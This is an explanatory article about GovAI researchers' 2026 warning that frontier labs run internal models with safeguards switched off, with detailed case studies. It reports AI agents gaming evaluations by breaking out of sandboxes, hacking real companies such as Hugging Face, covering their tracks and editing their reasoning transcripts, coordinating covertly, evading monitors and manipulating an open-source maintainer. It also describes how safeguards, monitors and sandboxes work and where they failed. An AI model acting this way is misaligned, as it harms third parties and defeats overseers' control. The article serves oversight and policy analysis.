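# Alan Chan and Sam Manning's warning that AI labs run internal models without safeguards

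## The warning of September 2026 and who gave it

Alan Chan and Sam Manning are researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a think tank that studies how governments and companies should handle artificial intelligence. On 29 September 2026 they told reporters at a briefing in Washington that AI companies run powerful models internally with safety measures missing, and that the companies' own assurances about safety are not enough. Gioino (2026) reported their remarks in *'We can't trust them completely'*, published in the business magazine Fortune on 2 October.

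The briefing came one day after the release of a paper that both men coauthored. In *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Chan, Winter, Barto and colleagues (2026) warned that AI could soon speed up its own development. Their coauthors include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic cofounder, Jack Clark. The paper is about a future risk, but at the briefing, according to Gioino, Chan and Manning spent most of their time on what they said was already going wrong.

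### Frontier labs, agents and internal deployment

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable AI models. The word "lab" is a little misleading, since these are businesses that sell access to their models.

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps by using software tools. It might run a command on a computer, read the result, change its approach and try again, for hours, with nobody watching. *Visibility into AI Agents*, one of Chan's earlier papers, described agents as "systems capable of pursuing complex goals with limited supervision". In a chat window, a person reads each of a model's replies and decides what to do with it. An agent acts on its own output, so its mistakes can do damage directly.

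Internal deployment is a company's use of its own model for research, coding or testing, whether or not it ever releases the model. A release date is therefore a poor guide to when a model is first used. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that frontier labs often use new models for AI research before releasing them to the public. The gap between internal use and public release may widen. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers, of whom 17 expected companies to increasingly keep systems with advanced research abilities for internal use. This forecast comes from a small group of people who know the field.

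Some outside testers told the news site Axios in July 2026 that they were getting days rather than weeks with a model before its release (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argued that release was the wrong moment to guard anyway: "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." Chan and Manning's warning follows this line of thought, which others had voiced before them.

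### Chan, Manning and GovAI

GovAI's staff page lists Alan Chan as a senior research fellow with a doctorate from Mila, the AI institute in Quebec. He works on the governance of agents, and much of his writing is about how people who did not build an agent can find out what it is and what it has done. *IDs for AI Systems* starts from the problem that users may be unable to check whether a system holds a given safety certification. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* starts from the expectation that harmful events will multiply as companies deploy more agents. Events in the summer of 2026 gave that expectation some support.

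Manning's background is in economics. GovAI's staff page *Sam Manning* describes his work on a randomised trial of a guaranteed income and on measuring the economic effects of frontier AI, including *GPTs are GPTs*, a paper on how far language models could affect the tasks people do at work. He has also published *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, which proposes judging how independently an agent operates by inspecting its code. Before joining GovAI he did research at OpenAI, whose models caused the best known of the incidents he and Chan discussed.

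Allan Dafoe, then an associate professor at Oxford, founded GovAI in 2018 within the university's Future of Humanity Institute, and it has been an independent non-profit since 2021. It focuses mainly on the threat that general-purpose AI may pose to security. GovAI has close ties to the industry it studies. Dafoe later took a senior post at DeepMind, and other alumni have gone to OpenAI and Anthropic. But in an older conflict-of-interest statement, GovAI named the foundation Open Philanthropy as its largest funder and ruled out donations from for-profit organisations.

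Neither Chan nor Manning works at a frontier lab, and Chan drew his conclusion about published safety tests from public incidents, so they were not whistleblowers. They were not hostile to the labs either. But they did have a policy to promote. Their paper from the day before asks governments to place auditors inside frontier AI companies, a proposal that makes most sense if the companies' own reports fall short.

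### Six claims

Gioino quotes the two men in fragments that contain six separate claims. A reader could accept some of these and reject others.

1. Models inside the labs may have had little safety testing. Before anyone outside sees them, Chan said, such models "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". To some extent this has to be true, because a company must run a new model in order to test it. It becomes a worry when the model has access to real systems, or a share of the company's real work, while the testing is unfinished.

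2. Labs have not put internal safeguards in place. A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent, detect or limit harm from a model, and Chan's words were that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". They leave open which measures he meant and at which companies. Nor do they contain any comparison with the public versions of the same models. That comparison comes from Anthropic. In July the company disclosed that Claude models had broken into three companies in the course of tests, and that the monitoring and classifiers that guard its public versions had not been running at the time. (A classifier is a separate program that flags or blocks dangerous inputs and outputs.)

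3. This may have contributed to recent incidents. Chan mentioned two shortcomings, running with "cyber safeguards off" and "not doing enough red teaming", which means attacking a model or its defences on purpose to find the weak points. He called them "potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents" and tied the remark to no specific case. Elsewhere in the article he points to an attack by an autonomous agent on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, and OpenAI has said that its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during the test that led to that attack. The step from there to "the missing safeguards caused it" is one that the reader has to take alone. A safeguard can be off during an accident that it would not have stopped.

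4. Published evaluations may not represent actual use. The tests that labs publish before releasing a model, Chan said, "maybe have not been representative" of "where the model has actually been used". An evaluation could be careful and honest and still fail in this way, if the company ran it under one set of conditions and used the model under another.

5. Outsiders cannot rely entirely on the labs' own reports. "We can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models," Chan said. This falls well short of an accusation of lying. The problem has more to do with who decides what comes out. Newton (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, pointed out that nothing had required OpenAI to publish as much as it did about the attack, and that it had let outside researchers examine the episode by its own choice. Dependence of this kind may affect the examiners too.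 Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation group METR and a different person from Alan Chan, told Axios that testers who rely on voluntary access "have to stay on their good side".

6. The AI tools that investigators used to review the agents' records are unreliable. Chan called them "super, super unreliable". Investigators use such tools because agents generate so much activity that people cannot realistically keep up without more AI, as one researcher put it in Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). Manning described a separate difficulty. The agents in the Hugging Face incident, he said, "were trying to, like, cover their tracks" and to modify their reasoning transcripts, the written record of how a model works through a task. If an agent succeeds in that, the record is wrong before any reviewer opens it, and a better reviewing tool would only partly help.

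The second and fifth claims are compatible, but they fit together awkwardly. Much of what the public knows about missing safeguards comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which Chan says nobody should trust completely. Their admissions are still useful evidence, since an embarrassing admission deserves more belief than a reassurance. But some failures may never be admitted. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in the Hugging Face case, the victim announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed days later that its models were responsible. An internal failure that harmed no outside company would have had no victim to announce it. The known cases are therefore probably a poor sample of what has gone wrong inside the labs, and they could mislead in either direction about how common such failures are.

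### The headline and the quotations

Fortune presented the warning more boldly than Chan had. Its headline said that "labs are running models with the safeguards off behind closed doors". The article's summary attributes to Chan and Manning the claim that "many times" internal safeguards have not been deployed, and its opening sentence says that labs "often" run their most powerful models with "key safeguards switched off". A photo caption goes furthest, attributing to Chan the claim that "there aren't valid safety mechanisms in place".

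Chan hedges his quoted remarks with *necessarily*, *potentially*, *maybe* and *completely*, and he doesn't say in them how often safeguards were missing. "Many times" appears outside the quotation marks in Fortune's summary, and "often" is Gioino's own word. Either may be a fair paraphrase of something Chan said in the room, but the quotations establish only that he thinks safeguards have been missing, not in how many models or for how long. The caption is harder to defend because it turns a claim that some safeguards were off into a claim that no valid ones exist. The opening is more careful about published evaluations, where a "may not" preserves Chan's caution.

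The companies' admissions support the claim that labs have run some tests of powerful models with safeguards off, and that some of those tests went badly wrong. OpenAI was running an internal evaluation when its agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic was testing Claude when the model hacked the three companies. Testing is only one kind of internal deployment, though. Staff also use unreleased models to write code and run experiments, and neither admission shows which safeguards were on during that everyday work. Evidence about ordinary internal use is needed to show that labs often run their models without safeguards.

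### July to October 2026

Where an entry below gives the date of a Fortune report, the date comes from the earlier coverage to which Gioino links.

- 16 July: Hugging Face announces that it has detected an autonomous cyberattack on its infrastructure.
- 21 July: Fortune reports OpenAI's statement that the attackers were its own models, which had escaped a test environment to cheat on an evaluation.
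- 29 July: Fortune reports that the same agents had breached a second company.
- 31 July: Fortune reports that Anthropic's Claude models hacked three companies during testing.
- 6 August: Fortune reports that the OpenAI agents had been passing notes to one another for months before the attack.
- 26 August: Fortune covers OpenAI's technical report on the attack. An outside account appears the same day, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.
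- 26 September: Fortune reports another escape by OpenAI agents. OpenAI pauses training for the second time in three months.
- 28 September: Chan, Manning and their coauthors publish their paper. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, and Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, cover it that day.
- 29 September: Chan and Manning brief reporters in Washington.
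- 2 October: Fortune publishes its report of the briefing.
- 8 October: Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that the White House has launched a "Super Intelligence Force" to carry out an accord with six frontier AI developers. Under the plan, the Director of National Intelligence may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory body for safety and security standards.

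## What a safeguard is and why labs switch some off

A safeguard is any measure against harm from a model, and Chan did not specify which ones were missing internally. Frontier labs use many safeguards at once, and a model can have one at full strength while lacking another.

In 2026, for example, Anthropic released a single model under two names. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block work in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 is the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted, and only a small number of trusted partners can use it. Anthropic describes this arrangement in the model's system card, the report a company publishes about a model's tests and safeguards. Critics can therefore conclude little from the fact that a company runs a powerful model with some safeguards off unless they also know which safeguards are off, which are still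 on and who is using the model.

### Misuse and misalignment

Misuse is a person using a model to do harm, such as a criminal who wants help breaking into a bank. Misalignment is a model pursuing aims or methods its developers did not intend. An agent that breaks into another company's computers to find the answers to a test is misaligned, even if everyone who works with it is honest. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes how the company prepared to release its GPT-6 Astra model, makes the same distinction and adds that the danger of misaligned actions applies to internal development as well as public release.

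A lab has a fair reason to relax its misuse safeguards for its own staff. They are few, the company knows who they are, and some must handle dangerous material as part of their job. This reasoning fails if an employee is bribed, and it doesn't apply to misalignment. An agent that takes unauthorised actions is no safer because a trustworthy engineer started it, and inside the company it may have easier access to valuable things, such as the code for the next model.

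In practice, safeguards against misuse and misalignment overlap. A classifier that stops criminals from using a model to attack a network should also flag an agent that starts an attack unprompted, because it looks for hacking regardless of who initiated it. No malicious user was behind the break-in at Hugging Face, but OpenAI believes, based on tests it ran afterwards, that its production safeguards (those on its public products) would have prevented it. A lab that switches off a misuse safeguard may therefore also lose some protection against misalignment.

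### Six kinds of safeguard

Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, and this tendency becomes part of the model. It is mainly a defence against misuse, and an imperfect one. In OpenAI's cyber "jailbreak" tests, which use requests worded to get past the refusals, Astra declined 91.5% of requests and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, declined 59%. Developers also train models to stay within the task and permissions a user has given them, as a defence against misalignment.

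Refusals are part of the model, so a lab has to make another version to remove them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) uses the industry's term for such versions, "helpful-only" models, which answer any request, including harmful ones. Staff who use the ordinary version get its refusals too, but the part of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on internal deployment does not specify which version staff use.

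A classifier works outside the model, checking its inputs and outputs. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, classifiers check prompts to Fable 5 for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, building cutting-edge AI, and distillation (training one model on another's answers). A newer type, the activation classifier, inspects activity inside the model. Most classifiers on public products guard against misuse.

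The documentation of internal classifiers is less complete. One of Anthropic's risk assessments has a section on blocking classifiers in internal deployments. Anthropic also reports that a later model, Mythos 5.1, worked around safety classifiers or permission checks during internal use in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. These cases show that some classifiers were running on internal work and that Anthropic was checking on them.

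Labs also monitor users, since a harmful project can look innocent when someone splits it into many requests. OpenAI reviews activity after the fact, looks across several conversations at once, and makes Astra refuse more often for accounts it considers risky. OpenAI describes these protections against misuse as a measure for customers, and it mentions no equivalent for employees in its section on internal deployment.

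Monitoring an agent's actions is a different task because it looks for misbehaviour by the model itself. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a multi-stage system. Activation classifiers check every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which are slower and use more computing power. The investigators examine the agent's tool use, whatever reasoning is available and the full sequence of actions for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the system uses roughly 20% as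 much computing power as the models it monitors.

OpenAI used agent monitoring on internal work before using it in a public product, and it based the monitor for the public version of Astra on the internal one. Labs therefore don't always protect their products while leaving their internal models without safeguards.

In an earlier risk report, Anthropic listed a similar measure, automatic monitoring of how its staff use its coding agent, Claude Code, along with monitoring of changes to its code. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes extending this monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents. Anthropic calls the monitoring "offline", meaning that actions are reviewed after they happen, so it can uncover harm but not interrupt it. Google DeepMind has outlined monitoring, access restrictions and blocking for agents connected to its internal infrastructure,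 according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*.

OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when testers told it to try, and that it was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) raised a more basic objection to relying on such methods, which is that "detection is not prevention".

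Sandboxes can prevent harm as long as they are not breached. OpenAI describes its sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out a model's actions. Network limits determine what those computers can reach. Both measures work regardless of anyone's intentions, so they guard against misuse, misalignment and mistakes. OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for any work that runs code written by a model, and it has designed its network controls so that a single breach should not open a route to the internet. Anthropic's risk assessment also covers sandboxing, for both tests and internal deployments.

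An agent that edits a company's code and launches experiments on its computers can't work in a fully isolated sandbox, and each permission it receives weakens the isolation. A research agent will probably always be less isolated than a model taking a test.

OpenAI also protects the model itself by encrypting Astra's checkpoints, the saved copies of the model, and restricting access to them. Anyone who stole a checkpoint could run it without OpenAI's classifiers or monitoring.

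The last kind is testing before first use. OpenAI puts Astra through "blocking" alignment evaluations, which the model must pass before staff can start using it. Its use is then restricted for a period before it becomes widely available inside the company as a coding agent. The evaluations address Chan's complaint that internal models may not have gone through much safety testing. But OpenAI describes them as new and introduced them after the Hugging Face attack, so the complaint probably fits its earlier practice better than its current one.

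The timing of tests matters most for models that are never released. Anthropic disclosed in August that it has an internal model, called Model 2 in its risk report, that it has no plans to release. A company that runs a safety check only before release would never run it on such a model.

### How far outsiders have confirmed internal use

Most of this comes from the companies. Guidelight, a non-profit founded by Steven Adler, a former safety chief at OpenAI, has tried to compare them by looking at whether Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI keep track of what their own models do, test their warning systems, and can block or shut down risky behaviour. Nolan (2026) reported the results in Fortune on 20 August, in *The AI industry is getting better at spotting dangerous behavior*. Guidelight found that no company had fully put any of these basic safeguards in place. Anthropic and OpenAI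 did best, Google had the most detailed plans for future controls, and Meta and xAI were well behind. All five were better at noticing bad behaviour than at preventing or containing it.

Guidelight worked only from public documents, so a low score may mean that a company discloses little, as Nolan points out. OpenAI described its new monitoring only two days before her article, perhaps too late for the assessment to include it. The study is good evidence of how little the labs have documented, but less so of what they do.

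For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the evaluation group METR was given access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR wanted to know whether internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust against efforts to shut it down. If METR was right, the companies' internal safeguards in early 2026 were too weak to rule out a small rogue deployment.

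The companies had some influence over what METR published. They could withdraw silently and redact their own non-public information. METR also admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. These concessions are more likely to have made the labs look better than worse, so they are no reason to doubt the worrying part of the conclusion.

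### Four situations that people call "off"

Sometimes a safeguard is on and fails. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June to suspicious activity, which responders traced to the company's agents. The on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. They might have responded to another alarm the same way. A rule about when people must stop a run would have had a better chance of working, and OpenAI announced such a rule, the 30-minute rule, in August.

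In other cases a company has a safeguard but has never applied it to some of its own people or work. In May 2025 Anthropic first released models with classifiers meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these classifiers did not run on chats with the company's contractors until April 2026. The 133 million figure counts all the unfiltered chats, so it doesn't show how many, if any, had to do with weapons. But the usual excuse for relaxing misuse safeguards, that the company knows and trusts the people involved, is weaker for a large body of contractors than for a small research team.

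Anthropic is also building controls to keep its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than the company intends, which suggests that employees could make that mistake.

OpenAI's monitoring also had a gap. Before the summer, it concentrated on internal deployments of frontier models and on the most advanced training runs, which OpenAI considered the riskiest work. OpenAI admits that the monitoring was "not applied to all inference and training runs using tools", where inference means running a model after training. By this account, everyday internal use was among the more closely monitored activities at the company, which counts against the broadest reading of Chan's remark.

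A third possibility is that nobody has built the safeguard yet. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that can work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI gave some staff limited, monitored access to it, and the model then did things that OpenAI had not anticipated in its existing tests. In one case it published a result outside the company despite being told to post only to an internal channel. Many of the existing controls checked one step at a time, so they could miss an unacceptable sequence of steps that each looked acceptable. OpenAI paused access, built a monitor that follows the whole sequence, trained the model further and then restored limited access.

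OpenAI tested the new monitor by replaying some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This is modest evidence, because the sample was small and the replays were imperfect copies. OpenAI presents the episode as an argument for starting with limited access and learning from what goes wrong, which is reasonable because no test can anticipate everything. But it also means that staff were using the model on real systems before the company had the safeguards it turned out to need, which is close to what Chan described.

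Finally, a lab may remove a safeguard to run a test. Chan's phrase about running with "cyber safeguards off" fits this case best, and labs have the strongest justification for it.

### Why testers remove refusals

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do at its best, and refusals distort the result. Suppose a model can solve 80 out of 100 hacking tasks but declines half of the tasks it receives, whatever their difficulty. It will score about 40, and a reader would wrongly conclude that it is mediocre at hacking.

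Astra shows how much a model's willingness to help can differ from its ability. It refused 91.5% of requests in the jailbreak tests but scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests how well a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI measured Astra's capabilities using the access it gives defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue, not the default public settings. Had it tested only the public settings, it might have missed that Astra belongs in the highest risk category of its safety policy, which triggers the strictest safeguards. A lab also needs to know what a model can do when it doesn't refuse, because refusals can fail and a stolen model may lose them altogether.

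This reasoning predates the incidents of 2026. In 2025 OpenAI said outside organisations had tested its models for cyber and biological dangers both with and without safeguards. For two of its releases, biology experts tried their own scenarios on a helpful-only model and scored how much it would help a novice compared with someone like themselves. They would have learned very little from a model that kept refusing. OpenAI gave the same reason for leaving its production classifiers off in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, saying it wanted to estimate the models' maximum cyber capabilities.

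The argument for switching safeguards off during capability tests is sound, but it applies only to safeguards that change the score, such as refusals and classifiers that block answers. A lab can still measure an agent's full ability while a monitor watches it and alerts a person, and while the test is isolated from the outside world.

OpenAI has done something like this. It gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and planted bait nearby to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems when they got stuck. The safeguards ran in "observation-only mode", monitoring the models without intervening. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went for the bait in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. These results come from a simulation with the cyber safeguards inactive, so they don't describe how either model behaves in normal use. They do show that a lab can keep monitoring a model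 while letting it act unblocked to learn what it does.

OpenAI's August policy now requires monitoring in every evaluation that involves tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. Anthropic, whose incidents took place on outside testers' systems, has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of best practices.

Isolation is harder to guarantee than monitoring. OpenAI described its test environment as "highly isolated", but the agents still got out. Making a test realistic also makes isolation harder. Dan Lahav runs Irregular, the security firm that carried out the evaluations in which Claude and a Meta model reached real companies. He told Nolan that finding out whether an AI can harm a real network requires a realistic network, sometimes with connections that resemble the real internet. Mistakes in a more realistic setup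 can do more damage.

This is an argument for more monitoring, since containment will sometimes fail. The best argument against monitoring every test is that it takes 20% of the computing power, which matters to a company that runs models on a huge scale. But it makes little sense to save computing power on a test where the lab removes a model's refusals and asks it to attack things.

### One model in three settings

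The table below shows Astra in three settings as of September 2026. The entries come from OpenAI's documents, except those marked "illustrative" in the middle column, which assume that OpenAI tests Astra with the production classifiers off, as it did with other models in July. "Not stated" means that OpenAI's section on internal deployment does not specify.

| Safeguard | Public product | Cyber capability test | Internal research agent |
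|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | On, and stricter for risky accounts | Reduced or removed (illustrative) | Not stated |
| Classifiers against misuse | On | Off (illustrative) | Not stated |
| Monitoring of users | On | No outside user (illustrative) | Not stated |
| Monitoring of the agent's actions | On when it uses tools | On when it uses tools | On when it uses tools |
| Sandbox and network limits | Varies by product (illustrative) | On, at the strictest level | On, at the strictest level |
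| Testing before first use | Safety tests before release | Part of that testing (illustrative) | Alignment tests, then restricted use |

OpenAI documents the research agent's safeguards against misalignment but does not specify those against misuse. One would expect this from a company that trusts its staff more than its models. But a classifier meant to stop people from using the agent to hack can also catch an agent that starts hacking on its own, so the blank in the second row matters for misalignment too. OpenAI could fill it in with one sentence.

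The table's entries are OpenAI's own descriptions of its rules, and some of those rules were only weeks old. The company began requiring monitoring for all of Astra's tool use after 7 August, when it determined that the model might have reached the highest level of cyber risk. In June the entries in the fourth row would have varied more, because OpenAI was then concentrating its monitoring on internal deployments and major training runs. Coverage may well have been thinnest in the middle column, where the classifiers were already off.

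## The incidents of 2026 and whether missing safeguards caused them

Most of the best documented incidents of 2026 happened during cyber capability tests, where labs remove the most safeguards. That makes it plausible that missing safeguards were "potentially a factor", as Chan put it, but doesn't prove it. Testers also tell the model to attack something, let it work for hours and sometimes give it a task with no solution. Any of these might explain an attack on a real company.

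The figures in the table come from the organisations involved, except for the number of agents in the Hugging Face attack, which METR estimated.

| Incident | When | Models | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents, Hugging Face and a Modal customer | 8 to 19 July | An internal prototype never meant for release; GPT-5.6 Sol, already released | Roughly 1,200 agents in contact with one another, 700 of them in the attack |
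| Claude in Irregular's exercises | January, then from April | An early Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, in pre-release tests | Seven runs |
| OpenAI's models in Irregular's exercises | Reported 29 July | Not named | One real website |
| UK AI Security Institute | 25 to 28 July | Mythos 5, open to selected partners; GPT-5.6 Sol | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs |
| OpenAI's second escape | 20 September | An internal research model in training | One agent |

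### Hugging Face and the second company

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, when some of the agents reached the internet and began looking there for the answers. A prototype that OpenAI calls Internal Model 1 was responsible for most of the activity. According to the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent took control on 9 July of an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running. Axios' *Second OpenAI agent incident tied to cybersecurity testing benchmark* (2026) linked the application to CyberGym, the project behind ExploitGym, so the agent was still looking for the test answers. The agents broke into the application two days before they ran any code on Hugging Face's servers, although news reports called this the second company affected.

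Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on dozens of those servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). After copying the repositories, the agents turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster.

OpenAI (2026) had reduced the models' refusals for the test and left off its production classifiers. In its disclosure of 21 July, OpenAI said it had also "intentionally not enabled" the safeguards it had described the day before for its long-running model, including a monitor that can pause a session. OpenAI's explanation that the test was aimed at cyber vulnerabilities doesn't explain why the monitor was left off. The company's existing monitoring of its models' written reasoning, which covered most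 internal coding work, did not cover this test either.

OpenAI admitted more broadly in its technical report that research workloads such as training and evaluation "often do not include" the safeguards on its public products. This admission is the best support so far for the word "often" in Fortune's account of the briefing, although it doesn't cover staff's everyday work.

Some security monitoring was running, and it worked better than the response to its alerts. An internal team had noticed agents getting online in late May, and the on-call staff let the evaluation continue after the alert of 27 June. On 5 July another alert led responders to shut down the software service that the agents had taken over and revoke the agents' credentials. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. It stopped the runs only in response to an alert on 19 July.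 Hugging Face had announced the attack by then. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had also contacted Hugging Face, as one customer among many, to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe.

OpenAI later tested what the missing safeguards would have done. When it added the standing instructions and supporting software from its public products, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 in some experiments. An automatic reviewer that checks risky actions before customers' agents take them would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. The reasoning monitor OpenAI was using by late August would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach.

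These results are impressive, but they probably overstate how well the safeguards would have worked in July, because OpenAI had since improved its monitoring methods with the benefit of hindsight. OpenAI also found that the classifiers would have flagged the models' work on ExploitGym as unsafe, but that work consisted of hacking, so the classifiers would have prevented the attack by preventing the test. Of the safeguards that were off, the reasoning monitor is the one whose absence most plausibly caused the attack, because OpenAI could have run it and still conducted the test.

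### Anthropic's disclosures

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic reported three incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and a fourth in September that its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

All four incidents took place in exercises that Irregular had built, in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misconfiguration.

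Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to share its name with the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. The internal research model broke into one company's application and stopped when it concluded that the company was real. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into third parties after failing to find a way to abort its task.

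Anthropic had deliberately left off its classifiers and its usual monitoring for misuse, but it had kept the models' safety training, so these were not helpful-only versions. The models were connected to the internet by accident, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed. Anthropic admitted in August that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and that it had generally reviewed only a sample of such transcripts afterwards. The January incident was not discovered until August. Anthropic initially reached two of the three companies in the first disclosure, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

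In July Anthropic asserted that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour. By September it had tested this on the three incidents it had studied in depth, with mixed results. It found that the cyber classifiers on Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and that the classifiers that check autonomous actions in Claude Code would have blocked two. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour. But another new monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 incident, the one that worries Anthropic most. The model's written insistence that it was in a simulation had misled the monitor too.

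An OpenAI model was involved in a nearly identical accident during Irregular's exercises. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that the model had exploited a real website whose name matched the fictional target's, again with reduced safeguards and an internet connection that should have been closed. A source told Axios that the companies involved had not fully agreed on how to run the tests or which safeguards to use (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*).

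Meta and Google have confirmed cases of their own. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

### The UK AI Security Institute's 19 actions

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models, so its incident did not involve a lab using a model internally. It is still a useful comparison because AISI had deliberately opened the internet connection. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, and both were common practice in such tests.

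AISI ran one cyber challenge 122 times with seven models. In the most serious sequence of events, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it notes that in several cases the outcome depended on someone's vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

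AISI's general security systems detected unusual data transfers only on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff ended every run within an hour. AISI believes that dedicated real-time monitoring of the test could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. The classifiers would probably have stopped some of the behaviour too, but also much of the exercise itself.

AISI's figures also allow a rough comparison between two models running without their classifiers. Sol took two of the 19 actions, both in one of its 35 runs. Mythos 5 took the other 17, in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. The numbers are small, and the runs were not independent, since later agents found and used what earlier ones had left behind. But the difference between the models suggests that the missing classifiers explain only part of what happened.

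### OpenAI's second escape

The September incident is the hardest to reconcile with Chan's claim. OpenAI had announced tighter isolation and monitoring on 18 August. On 20 September, an agent in training was trying to work out who had written a blog post. When it couldn't find the answer with its search tool, it found a route to a public chatbot and asked it questions. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, noted that this was the first such escape OpenAI had reported since the August changes. The task had nothing to do with hacking, and OpenAI has given no sign that it had relaxed any safeguard for a test.

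Monitoring caught the agent in about 15 minutes. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reported that the system that should then have automatically ended the run failed, and the agent kept going for roughly two and a half hours until staff shut it down. Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026) discussed the delay alongside American lawmakers' push for AI "kill switches". Another safeguard was missing, because a system that watches for unusual network activity did not cover this training environment, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI又停训了* (2026), and some earlier attempts had not triggered alerts of the proper severity. Better coverage might have exposed the gap before 20 September. OpenAI stopped all use of its most capable models until it had closed the gap and done more red teaming.

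The known harm was slight, a few questions to a chatbot, but not everything OpenAI disclosed that autumn was as minor. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) described 18,000 messages that agents had left on a German website over six weeks. OpenAI has called this behaviour misalignment, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. In mid-September OpenAI reported six more incidents, the first under a new disclosure framework, according to Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026). Later that month it reported unexpected activity on American government websites (ABC News, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, 2026).

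Four more incidents followed in October, involving financial, medical and government data. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI rated two of them "critical" and took months to discover or disclose them. Such long delays suggest that nobody was watching this activity closely for much of the year.

### Rival explanations

A missing safeguard explains why nothing stopped a model's attack, but seldom why the model attacked anyone. Four other explanations could replace Chan's, or at least add to it.

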